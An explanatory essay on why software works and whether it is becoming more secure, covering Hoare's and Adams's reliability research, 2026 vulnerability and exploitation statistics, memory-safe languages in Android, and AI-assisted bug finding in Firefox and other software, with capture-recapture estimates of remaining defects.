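Proof also had an indirect influence. Research on how to reason about programs encouraged programmers to stop using unrestricted jumps from one place in the code to another, to let the computer check that a program never treats, say, a name as a number, and to hide the inner workings of each module from the others. Hoare could perhaps have given this last habit more weight, since without it nobody could safely change one part of a system of 10 million lines. Tandem's designers relied on the same separation to keep a failure in one module from spreading.

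Hoare's account is persuasive, but it rests mostly on conversations with programmers and managers at a few large companies. He had no measurements of how much each of the four causes contributed. Researchers have added little on the human side since then. The Shape of Code's *1970s the founding decade of software reliability research* (2024) says the two factors they rarely study are the people who build systems and the people who use them.

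Hatton's data suggest that clean code is not the main explanation. He counted well-known kinds of mistake in 68 commercial C packages, totalling over 2 million lines, and weighted each mistake by its severity. The weighted average was 5.73 per thousand lines. Safety-critical systems, which included air traffic control and medical software, were only a little better, and one game scored better than two of the medical systems. If the safety-critical systems failed much less often than games do, the reason must largely be how people tested, protected and used them.

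Hoare believed early on that testing would become less and less effective as programs grew. Thirteen years after his paper, he wrote in *Retrospective* (Hoare, 2009) that he had got this "spectacularly wrong". He had not realised that tests "test the programmer, not the program". In his account, failed tests drive careless programmers out of the profession, and a high count of failures helps the others resist managers who want to deliver too early. He also regretted treating proof and testing as rivals.

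Hoare had expected fatal accidents to persuade the industry to adopt proof, but they did not. After a software error destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the managers first responded by testing more. Companies eventually became interested in proof because of attacks by hackers, who can exploit defects that no reasonable set of tests would reveal. Hoare's explanation of why software works therefore applies only to ordinary use.

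### Adams's rare defects

Hoare asked in 1996 whether anyone had observed his two kinds of error in practice. Edward Adams of IBM had published the most relevant data in 1984. IBM charged customers by how much they used their machines, so Adams could relate failures to hours of use. Jones notes that few other data sets on defects record usage.

According to Hatton's summary, Adams found that around 2 percent of the defects caused most of the failures. The rarest defects made up about a third of the total. Repairing one of them is almost pointless and may do harm, since Hatton also cites evidence that one correction in seven is itself faulty. Suppose a programmer repairs a defect that causes a failure once in 5,000 years, with a one-in-seven chance of introducing a new defect. If the new defect would cause a failure more often than about once in 700 years, the repair makes the program less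 reliable on average. A study at Tandem similarly recommended installing a software fix only if the defect was already causing outages, and otherwise waiting for the next major release.

Hoare applies this to a large, mature system whose customers report 100 new errors a year, each expected to occur only once in 5,000 years. Such a system must contain about half a million errors. Even if programmers corrected every error as it appeared and never made a new one, they would need a thousand years to reduce the error rate by 20 percent.

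However, failure rates vary smoothly over an enormous range, so the data do not really support two separate kinds of defect. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, attribute this variation to the way programs branch. A defect can cause a failure only if the program reaches it, which may require a series of decisions to go a particular way. The chance of reaching it is the product of the chances at each decision. Code behind ten decisions, each of which goes the right way one time in five, runs only once in about 10 million passes.

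When many varying factors multiply together, the results tend towards a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. Bishop and Bloomfield tested the idea on a program of about 10,000 lines, written for the European Space Agency, that calculates settings for an antenna array. They measured how often each block of code ran and how often 28 known defects caused wrong results. The block rates were close to log-normal, and the defects' failure rates came close to the prediction. This is one fairly small program, but a log-normal distribution also fits the IBM data and records from Stratus, another maker of fault-tolerant computers.

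The width of the bell curve, σ, was between 2.5 and 3.6 for these IBM and Stratus products. With σ = 3, the most active 2 percent of defects account for about 83 percent of all failures, which agrees well with Adams's finding. The less active half of the defects accounts for about 0.1 percent, so repairing only those defects would make no noticeable difference.

### Fast improvement, then slow

Such uneven failure rates explain why reliability grows quickly at first and slowly later. For example, an invented program has 1,111 defects. One causes 100 failures a year, ten cause one a year each, a hundred cause one a century each, and a thousand cause one every 10,000 years each. Programmers repair each defect after its first failure and introduce no new ones. The table gives the expected results.

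| Total use so far | Failures per year | Defects left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 111 | 1,111 |
| 1 year | 4.8 | 1,103 |
| 10 years | 1.0 | 1,089 |
| 100 years | 0.47 | 1,027 |

Each repair tends to reduce the failure rate less than the one before. In the first year, programmers repair about eight defects and the failure rate falls 23-fold. Between year 10 and year 100, they repair more than 60 and the rate only halves.

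The upper bound of N/(eT) on the failure rate, first derived by Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, behaves the same way. It halves only when the total use T doubles, which takes one more year for a program that has been used for a year and fifty more for a program that has been used for fifty.

The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) warns that, in practice, reliability often fails to improve steadily during development because corrections sometimes add defects. Hoare notes that the error rate rises sharply again whenever the supplier delivers a new version. A third of Tandem's failures came from new products, which fits this pattern.

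New patterns of use can also undo some of the improvement. The Shape of Code describes an experiment in which the number of defects found varied by about 10 to 20 percent between random samples of input drawn from the same pattern. Changing the pattern had a considerably larger effect.

### What new code lacks

Much of the reliability of today's software comes from years of use and is hard to see in the code. After a century of use, the program in the invented example has only 8 percent fewer defects than when it was new, but it fails almost 240 times less often.

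New code starts at the top of the table, whether it is a new product or a careful rewrite of an old one, and whether people or AI agents write it. A rewrite with as many defects as the old version had at release will fail about as often as the old version did then, unless its makers find the active defects some other way. They can keep the old tests, which preserve some of the lessons from earlier failures. But those tests tend to cover only some of the code, and they can't include problems that users learned to avoid without reporting them. Statistical models can predict a program's reliability accurately once it has produced enough failure data in representative use, as Fenton and Neil note, but a new program has no such data.

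New code can catch up faster when more copies are running. A program on a million machines accumulates a century of use in less than an hour, although its programmers need much longer to make repairs. A control system installed in ten power stations takes ten years to accumulate as much. But wide distribution can also expose everybody to the same defect at once, as CrowdStrike's customers found. Sending an update to a thousand machines for one day gives it almost three years of use before anyone else depends on it. CrowdStrike has since begun to release such updates in stages.

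## Has software become more secure?

People published more than twice as many vulnerabilities in 2026 as in 2025, mainly because they searched harder and catalogued more of what they found. The rise therefore does not show that software became less secure. Attackers are also exploiting more vulnerabilities than before, but still only a small share of those published. Code seems to become more secure with age, but slowly. The clearest improvement comes from memory-safe languages, which have nearly eliminated one major class of vulnerability from new code in Google's Android.

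### The CVE count

The table adds up the monthly figures in *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a data set from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI.

| Year | CVE entries published | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 14,287 | |
| 2021 | 19,862 | +39% |
| 2022 | 24,647 | +24% |
| 2023 | 28,312 | +15% |
| 2024 | 39,718 | +40% |
| 2025 | 47,801 | +20% |
| 2026, to 5 December | 109,348 | +129% |

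Most of the growth in 2026 came late in the year. The monthly total was 4,275 in January, 5,649 in April and 17,223 in November. Other counts differ by a few percent, which is small compared with a doubling. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for the year by 13 November, and that another count was 97,664 the next morning.

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) forecasts the number of CVE entries each year. In February it predicted 59,427 for 2026, with a 90 percent chance of a total between 30,012 and 117,673, according to the press release in DRJ's *FIRST Releases 2026 Vulnerability Report, Projecting Record-Breaking Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (2026). By June it expected about 66,000, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).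 If people keep publishing entries at November's rate, the total will pass 117,673, the top of February's range, around 20 December.

### Why the count rose

Two organisations account for most of the growth early in the year. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) compared January to April with the same months of 2025. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, went from 785 entries to 4,313, partly by giving CVE numbers to old security notices that had none. VulnCheck went from 26 to 837 by numbering vulnerabilities that no other organisation had claimed. Together they added 4,339 entries. Epoch AI's total for all organisations rose by 4,323, so the changes at the others roughly cancelled out.

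Gamblin also wrote that the total was running 46 percent above FIRST's forecast, but that figure is doubtful because it is based on a forecast of 43,757 for the year, while the forecast in FIRST's own release was 59,427. Spread evenly over twelve months, FIRST's number implies about 19,800 entries by the end of April, and the actual total was only 2 percent higher. The total did not rise far above the forecast until later in the year.

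GitHub's rise may not be due only to a backlog. AppSec Adventures' *The First CVE Wave* (2026) reports GitHub's statement that the increase was spread across many reporters and projects. This rules out a single prolific source, but it is consistent with both GitHub working through a backlog and many people searching harder.

Cataloguing cannot plausibly explain what happened after April. Gamblin expected GitHub and VulnCheck together to publish about 10,800 entries from May to December, while all publishers combined had published 89,000 by 5 December. In November, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck said that AI-assisted search was behind "a majority of what we're seeing", according to KIberblick.

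Bressers works with the data, but the credits in the catalogue do not directly confirm this judgement. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, could attribute only 1,061 vulnerabilities in two sets of records to AI-assisted discovery, equal to about 3 percent of the entries published in the first half of the year. But finders don't have to say that they used AI, and the timing supports Bressers. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find vulnerabilities by itself, and gave selected organisations access to it. OpenAI launched a similar programme in May. The monthly total then tripled by November. Software makers also credit AI. Microsoft credited it when fixing a record 622 flaws in July, as The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) reports, and Oracle's July update fixed 1,449, against 309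 a year earlier.

Data on large software makers are the best check on the cataloguing explanation. Epoch AI (2026) counted only vulnerabilities rated high or critical and published by 21 organisations, such as Microsoft, Apple, Oracle and the Linux kernel project. This leaves out GitHub's notices about other people's code and all of VulnCheck's entries. The monthly record before the Mythos announcement was about 490, but the count rose to about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Epoch AI cautions that part of the rise may come from more interest in looking for vulnerabilities, not only from better tools. In either case, people were finding more, and nothing suggests that programmers at these organisations suddenly began to make five times as many serious mistakes.

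Many of the new entries are serious, at least by the standard ratings. About 50 percent of those published from January to November 2026 were rated high or critical, compared with 41 percent in 2025. These ratings mostly describe how easily someone could attack a flaw and what they would gain. Researchers at Google reserve "high-risk" for flaws that attackers could use reliably and widely without overcoming any major obstacle. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* that only 350 of August's vulnerabilities, or 3 percent, met that definition. Under the standard ratings, 57 percent of that month's entries were high or critical.

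A single organisation's rules can also distort the count for years. The Linux kernel project began assigning its own CVE numbers in February 2024 and gives one to nearly every fix, even if nobody has shown that the defect affects security. Trend Micro (2026) counts more than 5,800 of these entries, of which attackers have used about 0.02 percent, or roughly one. This policy contributed to the jump in 2024. A project with identical code that numbered only proven vulnerabilities would look far more secure.

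The count also lags behind discovery, because people who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker before publishing it. Anthropic (2026) says that by 2 November maintainers had received 5,087 reports of findings by its models, which had led to only 733 published notices. The count would probably keep growing for months even if everyone stopped searching for flaws today.

### Vulnerabilities that attackers use

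The number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit is closer to what users care about. At least three organisations keep lists of them, and all three lists have been growing.

| Average per month | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited, Google's count | 10.6 | 17.6 (January–August) | +67% |
| Newly exploited, VulnCheck's count | 75 (July–December) | 83 (January–June) | +10% |
| Additions to the US government's list | 20 | about 25 (projected) | about +20% |
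| All CVE entries | 3,983 | 7,114 (January–August) | +79% |

Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Its count covers vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited within the period. VulnCheck's total for the first half of 2026 is much higher, at 495, because it draws on many more sources and also includes old vulnerabilities when the first evidence of an attack appears. Attackers used 61 of the 495 against VulnCheck's decoy computers, and the government's shorter list included only 12 of those 61.

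Exploitation has grown more slowly than disclosure for several years. VulnCheck's ratio of newly exploited vulnerabilities to CVE entries published in the same period was 2.7 percent in late 2023. Its *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) puts the ratio at 1.9 percent in the first half of 2025 and 1.4 percent in the first half of 2026. Applied to Epoch AI's CVE totals, these percentages imply that newly exploited vulnerabilities rose by about a quarter between late 2023 and early 2026, from about 400 to 495 per half-year, while CVE entries rose by about 140 percent.

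Consistent with this, FIRST found in its June update that the vulnerabilities attackers were using, or seemed likely to use soon, created no more patching work than before. Gamblin similarly estimated that fewer than 1 percent of the new entries from GitHub and VulnCheck needed immediate action. It is fair to call the urgent workload flat in the spring, when VulnCheck's count had risen by only 10 percent.

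Exploitation most likely grew slowly until about the middle of 2026 and has grown much faster since. According to KIberblick, VulnCheck's ratio was still about 1.4 percent in November, but the number of exploited vulnerabilities for the year had reached 1,363. The ratio held steady because the total number of vulnerabilities was also growing fast. If VulnCheck counted the June and November figures in the same way, attackers began exploiting about 870 more vulnerabilities in the four and a half months after June, more than twice the monthly rate of the first half. Google's larger increase also covers July and August.

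There are good reasons for exploitation to lag behind discovery. Attackers need only a few reliable ways into the systems they want, so another thousand flaws in obscure libraries are of little use to them. Software makers also find many of the new flaws in their own products, and can release a fix before anyone else knows of the flaw. Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3 percent, about the same share as for vulnerabilities in general. But evidence of an attack often appears months or years after the vulnerability is published, so the figures for 2026 will rise.

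Attackers have also become faster. The median time between the publication of a vulnerability and the first evidence of its use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. In Google's data, zero-days, which attackers use before the maker knows about them, rose only from eight to 11 a month, while exploited vulnerabilities that the maker had already disclosed rose from about 2.5 to about seven a month. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to compare a program before and after a fix, which reveals what was wrong. After a security firm's AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software, the researchers saw one group exploit it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven days.

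A fix therefore protects the people who install it but endangers those who wait. Most of Tandem's customers in the 1980s chose to wait, which was often sensible when the danger was a rare crash. The US government can now require its agencies to install fixes for the most dangerous flaws within three days. That deadline leaves less time to discover that an update is itself faulty, as CrowdStrike's was.

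None of these lists measures damage. They count a vulnerability once, whether attackers used it against one company or a hundred thousand, and they omit attacks that nobody noticed.

### Does old code get safer?

Finding and fixing vulnerabilities makes a program much safer only if it removes a large share of them. If a program has 100 vulnerabilities and people fix 50 a year, attackers will soon have a much harder time finding one. If it has 10,000, fixing 50 leaves 99.5 percent of them, and announcing each fix helps attackers break into machines whose owners have not installed it.

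In 2004, the security researcher Eric Rescorla asked whether finding security holes was worthwhile. According to Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine*, he studied four operating systems and found no convincing fall in the rate of new vulnerability reports for FreeBSD 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 or Windows NT 4.0. The rate did fall for the other one, Red Hat 6.2, but other factors could have explained that. He estimated that finding half of a system's vulnerabilities took between ten months and three and a half years.

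Ozment and Schechter thought his data were too poor to settle the question. The database he used often failed to record that older versions of a program had the same flaw, so a vulnerability could look much newer than it was. They traced 140 vulnerabilities reported in OpenBSD between May 1998 and November 2005 back to the version in which each first appeared. OpenBSD's developers had long put security first, so if even their code showed no improvement, other systems presumably wouldn't either.

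It did improve. Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87, or 62 percent, were already in the software when the study began. People reported 58 of these original vulnerabilities in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. In a reliability growth model fitted to the data, the estimated reporting rate fell from one every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end. The model also estimates that people had found about two-thirds of the original vulnerabilities, which would leave about 42 undiscovered.

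This was slow progress for a team that cared so much about security. The median lifetime of the original vulnerabilities was at least 2.6 years, and it would have been longer if the study had included undiscovered ones. Old code also remained important because at least 61 percent of the lines in the last version had not changed since the first, seven and a half years earlier.

The decline has other possible explanations. Some of the people searching OpenBSD for vulnerabilities may have lost interest, and nobody recorded how many there were or how skilled they were. Only one of the seven models that Ozment and Schechter tried fitted the data acceptably. However, the developers also added protections that made the remaining vulnerabilities harder to exploit, and a count of vulnerabilities does not measure that improvement.

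The estimate of 42 remaining vulnerabilities also assumes that people keep searching in the same way. A new method can find flaws that the old methods would hardly ever have found. Fuzz testing in 2020 exposed defects in Unix utilities that dated from 1994, and Gamblin reports that one of Anthropic's models found 271 old defects that Mozilla fixed in a single version of Firefox. Reports can therefore rise again for code that seemed to have few flaws left. The 2026 surge may be partly due to new methods finding old flaws, which would leave fewer of them to find.

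Known vulnerabilities are rare compared with other defects. OpenBSD averaged 6.6 reported vulnerabilities per million lines, while Ozment and Schechter cite an estimate of 3,000 to 6,000 defects per million lines for well-written code. That is about one known vulnerability for every 500 to 900 defects. The highest density of reported vulnerabilities, 33 per million lines, was in new code for version 2.4, which introduced important encryption software. Such code attracts people who look for vulnerabilities, so it was not necessarily worse than the rest.

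A larger study by Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues, *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), later reached a similar conclusion about age. It estimated how long thousands of vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects had existed before they were fixed. The average was about four years, but it ranged from about two in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, to about seven in the encryption library OpenSSL. Vulnerabilities fixed in later years had been in the code for longer, mainly because the code was getting older. But they tended to be younger than the code around them, which suggests that code does have fewer vulnerabilities as it ages.

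The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, in which an undiscovered vulnerability is equally likely to be found each year, however old it is. With an average lifetime of four years, e^(−5/4), or 29 percent, of vulnerabilities would remain after five years. New code would then have about 3.5 times as many vulnerabilities per line as the same code five years later. This calculation covers only vulnerabilities that somebody eventually finds.

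### Memory-safe languages

If the number of vulnerabilities in old code slowly falls on its own, the quickest way to make a large system more secure may be to stop adding new ones. Google tried this with Android. Memory errors, such as writing past the end of the space set aside for some data, accounted for 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019. Google then wrote more and more new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages, and left most of the old C and C++ code in place.

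Memory-safety vulnerabilities had fallen to 24 percent of all vulnerabilities in Android by 2024, according to Jeff Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert of Google in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024). In 2025 the share fell below 20 percent for the first time. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to a projected 36 in 2024, so the share did not fall merely because other kinds became more common. If these vulnerabilities lasted four years on average, the number would have fallen only to about 64, even with no new memory errors. Vander Stoep and Rebert found that vulnerabilities in Android have shorter lifetimes, which could explain the faster decline.

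Android's overall security improved less than these figures suggest. If both percentages refer to the same yearly totals, vulnerabilities of all kinds fell from about 290 to 150, but those unrelated to memory rose from about 70 to a little over 110. People who used to look for memory errors may have turned to other flaws, or the growing system may have contained more of them. Google also improved its testing and added protections against memory errors over the same years, so the change of language may not explain the whole drop in those errors.

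Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025) reports that Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and had fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++ code.

The exact ratio means little, because it rests on a single vulnerability in the Rust code. If the true density were 1 per million lines, that much code would contain five on average, and there would still be about a 4 percent chance of seeing no more than one. A density that high is therefore unlikely but possible. The Rust code is also younger, so people have had less time to search it, and the programmers who chose Rust may have been unusually careful. The C and C++ figure is surprisingly high, at about 150 times the density of reported vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, probably because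 Google counted many flaws that its own staff found. But even a density of 1 per million lines for Rust would be less than a sixth of OpenBSD's, and OpenBSD's developers were exceptionally careful. Some improvement almost certainly remains after these corrections.

Rust doesn't rule out memory errors completely. Programmers can mark parts of a program as "unsafe", usually to control hardware or call old C code, and the compiler does not fully check those parts. About 4 percent of Android's Rust code was marked unsafe, and the one potential vulnerability was in that code.

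Memory safety also doesn't prevent the flaws in much of the software that attackers exploit most. Content management systems, which run websites, accounted for a third of the vulnerabilities on VulnCheck's list for the first half of 2026. Many were in WordPress plugins, which are written mostly in PHP, a language that already prevents memory errors in ordinary code. Typical flaws in these plugins let a visitor act as an administrator or insert commands into a database query.

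## What has AI bug-finding shown about defects nobody had found?

In 2026, AI models found hundreds of vulnerabilities in programs that people had been testing for decades. Those programs evidently contained many more defects than anyone had recorded. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Nobody knows how many defects remain, and the figures from late 2026 show no clear sign that they are running out.

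### The Firefox audit

Anthropic picked Firefox as a hard test. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies its models' abilities in areas such as hacking, said in Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* that researchers had examined the browser for decades and that fuzzers ran on it continuously. In two weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 bug reports. Mozilla judged 22 to be vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. Most of the others described crashes and logic errors with no direct effect on security. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* adds that 14 is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities Mozilla fixed in 2025.

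Mozilla's engineers then built their own search system and later ran it with a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. The table breaks down the fixes they released in April, using figures from Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*.

| Source of the bug report | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, for Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, for other releases | about 37 |
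| Other AI models in the same system | about 37 |
| Mozilla's other methods, such as fuzzing | about 37 |
| People outside Mozilla | 41 |

At its normal 2025 rate, Mozilla would have needed about 17 months to fix 423 bugs. AI models in Mozilla's system account for about four fifths of the total. The last two rows alone add up to about 78, roughly three times a normal month in 2025, though some of the outsiders probably used AI too.

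Of the 271 bugs, Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary browsing, such as opening a web page, could trigger the bug, not that anyone has shown how to attack Firefox with it. Mozilla's engineers rate bugs by their symptoms, such as a program using memory it has already released, and assume that a determined attacker could exploit them. An attacker would usually need a second flaw to escape the sandbox, the restricted process in which Firefox runs each site's content.

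One bug had been in Firefox's XML transformation code for 20 years, and another had been in its code for web form captions for 15. A third involved table cells that span several rows. Firefox stores the number of rows in a field that holds values up to 65,535, and it normally enforces that limit. But a span of zero has a special meaning in HTML, and a table that combined it with more than 65,535 rows got past the check. Fuzzers, which generate inputs at random, had missed this for years. They are unlikely to produce both conditions together, but a reader of the code can notice that one case avoids the limit.

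A bug that Firefox's users didn't notice for 20 years can't have caused many failures in ordinary use, so the audit is much stronger evidence about security than about everyday reliability. This fits Gray's and Hoare's accounts of large systems.

### Confirming a bug with a test case

Mozilla had tried AI models on its code before, including GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, but they raised too many false alarms. Anyone could generate a plausible report in seconds, and an engineer might spend hours finding out it was wrong.

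The new system requires the model to supply evidence for the bugs it reports. Each copy of the model is given one file, told that it contains a bug, and allowed to run Firefox. It forms a hypothesis about what might go wrong, writes a test case (for example, a web page that should trigger the fault) and runs it. If the test doesn't trigger a fault, the model can revise it or drop the idea. Other parts of the system remove duplicate reports and pass the rest to engineers, who judge the severity and write and test a fix. More than 100 people contributed code to this effort.

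This makes the Firefox count much more reliable than the counts of static analysis warnings in Coverity's reports, since many of those warnings pointed to nothing serious. It also limits what the Firefox count covers, because the method works best when a bug produces an unmistakable symptom, such as a crash.

The AI search also showed that an earlier defence in Firefox was blocking attacks. JavaScript objects can share a template called a prototype, and outside researchers had several times escaped the sandbox by tampering with prototypes that the privileged part of Firefox relied on. Mozilla's engineers had responded by freezing these prototypes by default instead of repairing each hole separately. When they read the logs of the AI search, they found many attempts to escape by this route, all blocked by the frozen prototypes. Like a memory-safe language, the change protects against holes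 that nobody has found yet. Repeated failed attacks by a capable model are better evidence of security than a low bug count.

### Audits of other software

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 12 named partners and about 40 other organisations through Project Glasswing. Several partners reported finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. At Microsoft, the model found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, the company's collaboration software, in April. The SharePoint figures come from an internal meeting slide that ProPublica describes in a story reprinted in Techdirt's *bug hunting*.

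Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. CyberScoop reports that the model found 23,019 potential vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Anthropic and six independent security firms checked 1,752 of those 6,202, and confirmed over 90 percent as real and over 62 percent as high or critical. If the checked reports were typical, the 6,202 would include about 3,800 serious vulnerabilities, or nearly four per project. That estimate may be too high if the reviewers started with the most convincing reports, and it excludes any vulnerabilities the model missed.

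Anthropic sells these models and supplied many of the figures, so some caution is reasonable. But the independent checks and Mozilla's own fixes make it very unlikely that most of the reported bugs are false positives.

### Bugs that crash nothing

A logic bug breaks a rule that the program should follow, often without any visible symptom. For example, a database might return the wrong rows, and fuzzing would usually miss the error. *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (Engler, Chen and colleagues, 2001) described the underlying difficulty, which is that programmers often leave the rules undocumented, so a tool lacks the rules it needs to check.

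Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested whether AI models can work out for themselves the rules a program should follow. Pogorelec (2026) describes the set-up in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*. The researchers took 21 logic bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026, mostly in the database SQLite and a library for PNG images, and gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each repair. The model scored if it submitted an input that made the old and repaired versions give different results. The researchers tried four methods, first with only the code and then with a statement of the rule that the bug broke.

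| Method | Bugs found from code alone | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof of correctness | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with AI help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution guided by AI | 0 | 2 |

In an informal proof, the model writes a step-by-step argument that the program is correct, and a step that fails points to a possible bug. Symbolic execution treats inputs as unknowns and works out which values make the program follow each path. In the trial with the rule, the model found 13 of the bugs while reading the code for symbolic execution, but the tool confirmed only two of them.

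The difference between the two columns suggests that the models struggled mainly to work out what the program should do. Once they had the rule, they found nearly every bug by reading and reasoning. A good specification is therefore useful even to people who never attempt a formal proof.

Because the researchers knew about the 21 bugs in advance, the test also works rather like seeding and shows what share of bugs a search misses. In code review without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. A clean report from Sonnet 4.5 would therefore have been almost no evidence that the code was free of such bugs. Even Mythos 5.2 might miss about six logic bugs for every 15 it finds. The true share missed is probably higher, since the test used only bugs that somebody had already found.

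While looking for the 21, the models found 316 other bugs. People had already fixed or recorded 189 of these, so 127 were new (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*). The researchers then examined software that other programs rely on for protection. The Linux kernel lets users load small programs into it, for instance to monitor network traffic, and a component called the eBPF verifier is meant to reject any that are unsafe. Informal proofs exposed more than 100 flaws in the verifier's reasoning.

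The same method found several dozen problems in Rust's guarantees, including one that lets a five-line program read memory after freeing it. The program uses only safe Rust, which should make this impossible, and the compiler had accepted such code since April 2019. Anthropic does not regard these problems as vulnerabilities in the usual sense, and they hardly affect the case for memory-safe languages, because few programmers would write such code by accident. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that attempts at full formal proofs have also exposed old bugs.

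### Estimating how many remain

Two independent searches of the same code can give an estimate of the total. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. If the first search finds a quarter of all the defects, it should also have found about a quarter of those that the second search finds. Write n₁ and n₂ for the numbers found and m for the number in common. Then m/n₂ ≈ n₁/N, so the total is

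N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If two searches find 100 and 80 defects, with 40 in common, the estimated total is 100 × 80 / 40 = 200. Together they have found 140, so about 60 remain.

The estimate is too low if both searches tend to find the same easy defects. For example, a hypothetical program might have 100 easy defects, of which each search finds 80 percent, and 900 hard ones, of which each finds 2 percent. Each search finds 98 defects, and about 64 are common to both. The formula gives a total of about 149, which implies that about 17 remain undiscovered. The actual number is about 868, and the two sets of results would not reveal the error.

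Real defects vary at least this much in how easy they are to find. Two AI models may also have learned from similar code and descriptions of bugs, so they probably miss many of the same defects. A model and a fuzzer would make a better pair. But if two searches concentrate on different parts of a program, they find too few of the same defects and the estimate comes out too high.

Firefox is nearly a real example. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports a second search, with a model from a different company. If both models had searched the same version of the code, and GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 of Mythos Preview's 271 bugs as well as its 81 new ones, the estimated total would be 271 × 162 / 81 = 542. If it had found only 20 of the 271, the estimate would be about 1,370. But the overlap is unknown, because OpenAI counted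 only new vulnerabilities and Mozilla had been repairing the old ones. Mozilla could get an estimate by running both models on a version from before the repairs, and should treat the result as a minimum.

### Can anyone find them all?

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, argued that "defects are finite" because people design software like Firefox in modules they can reason about, and that defenders can now find all of them. He added that an attacker could always spend months looking for one bug, while defenders had to find every bug. If finding bugs becomes easy for everyone, attackers lose that advantage. The Next Web also quotes Mozilla's observation that an elite human researcher could have found every bug the AI had found so far.

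A program that doesn't change contains a finite number of defects, but the observation about human researchers is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers only the bugs that the model found. In February, a search of Firefox with Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes. Mythos Preview then found 12 times as many bugs in mostly the same code. Part of the difference came from a longer and better organised search, but the first search had still left many bugs in Firefox.

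If the supply of undiscovered bugs were running out, Mozilla should be fixing them more slowly. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed about 354 security bugs, counting separately the 316 that Mozilla had bundled into three CVE entries. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) gives 167 for Firefox 159, released on 27 October, which is less than half as many. However, Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, report that Mozilla has released new versions more often since September. The spring releases came about four weeks apart. If the interval is now two weeks, Mozilla is fixing bugs almost as fast as in April.

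The number of vulnerabilities also varies a lot between releases. Antipov (2026), in *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими*, reports only 76 four weeks earlier. Severity doesn't suggest that the bugs are running out either, since Mozilla rated about 65 percent of the October bugs high, compared with 66 percent of the 271 in April.

Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) gives similar evidence from other products. It describes five new attacks, on Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux, that an unreleased model had developed over the preceding few months. Google, Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation were among the first partners in Project Glasswing, so they had been able to search for vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview since April.

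New code is a more lasting obstacle. Suppose programmers add 200 vulnerabilities a year and searchers find half of those present each year. The number present will settle at about 400, because finding half of 400 balances the 200 new ones. If searchers find 90 percent, it will settle at about 220. To get close to zero, programmers must also stop adding vulnerabilities. Mozilla plans to scan each change as it enters the code, which would help, but the scans will miss vulnerabilities the models can't yet recognise.

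Holley's claim is more plausible in a weaker form. Mozilla can make Firefox safe without finding every defect, as long as it finds the ones that would be worth an attacker's money to find and fixes them first.

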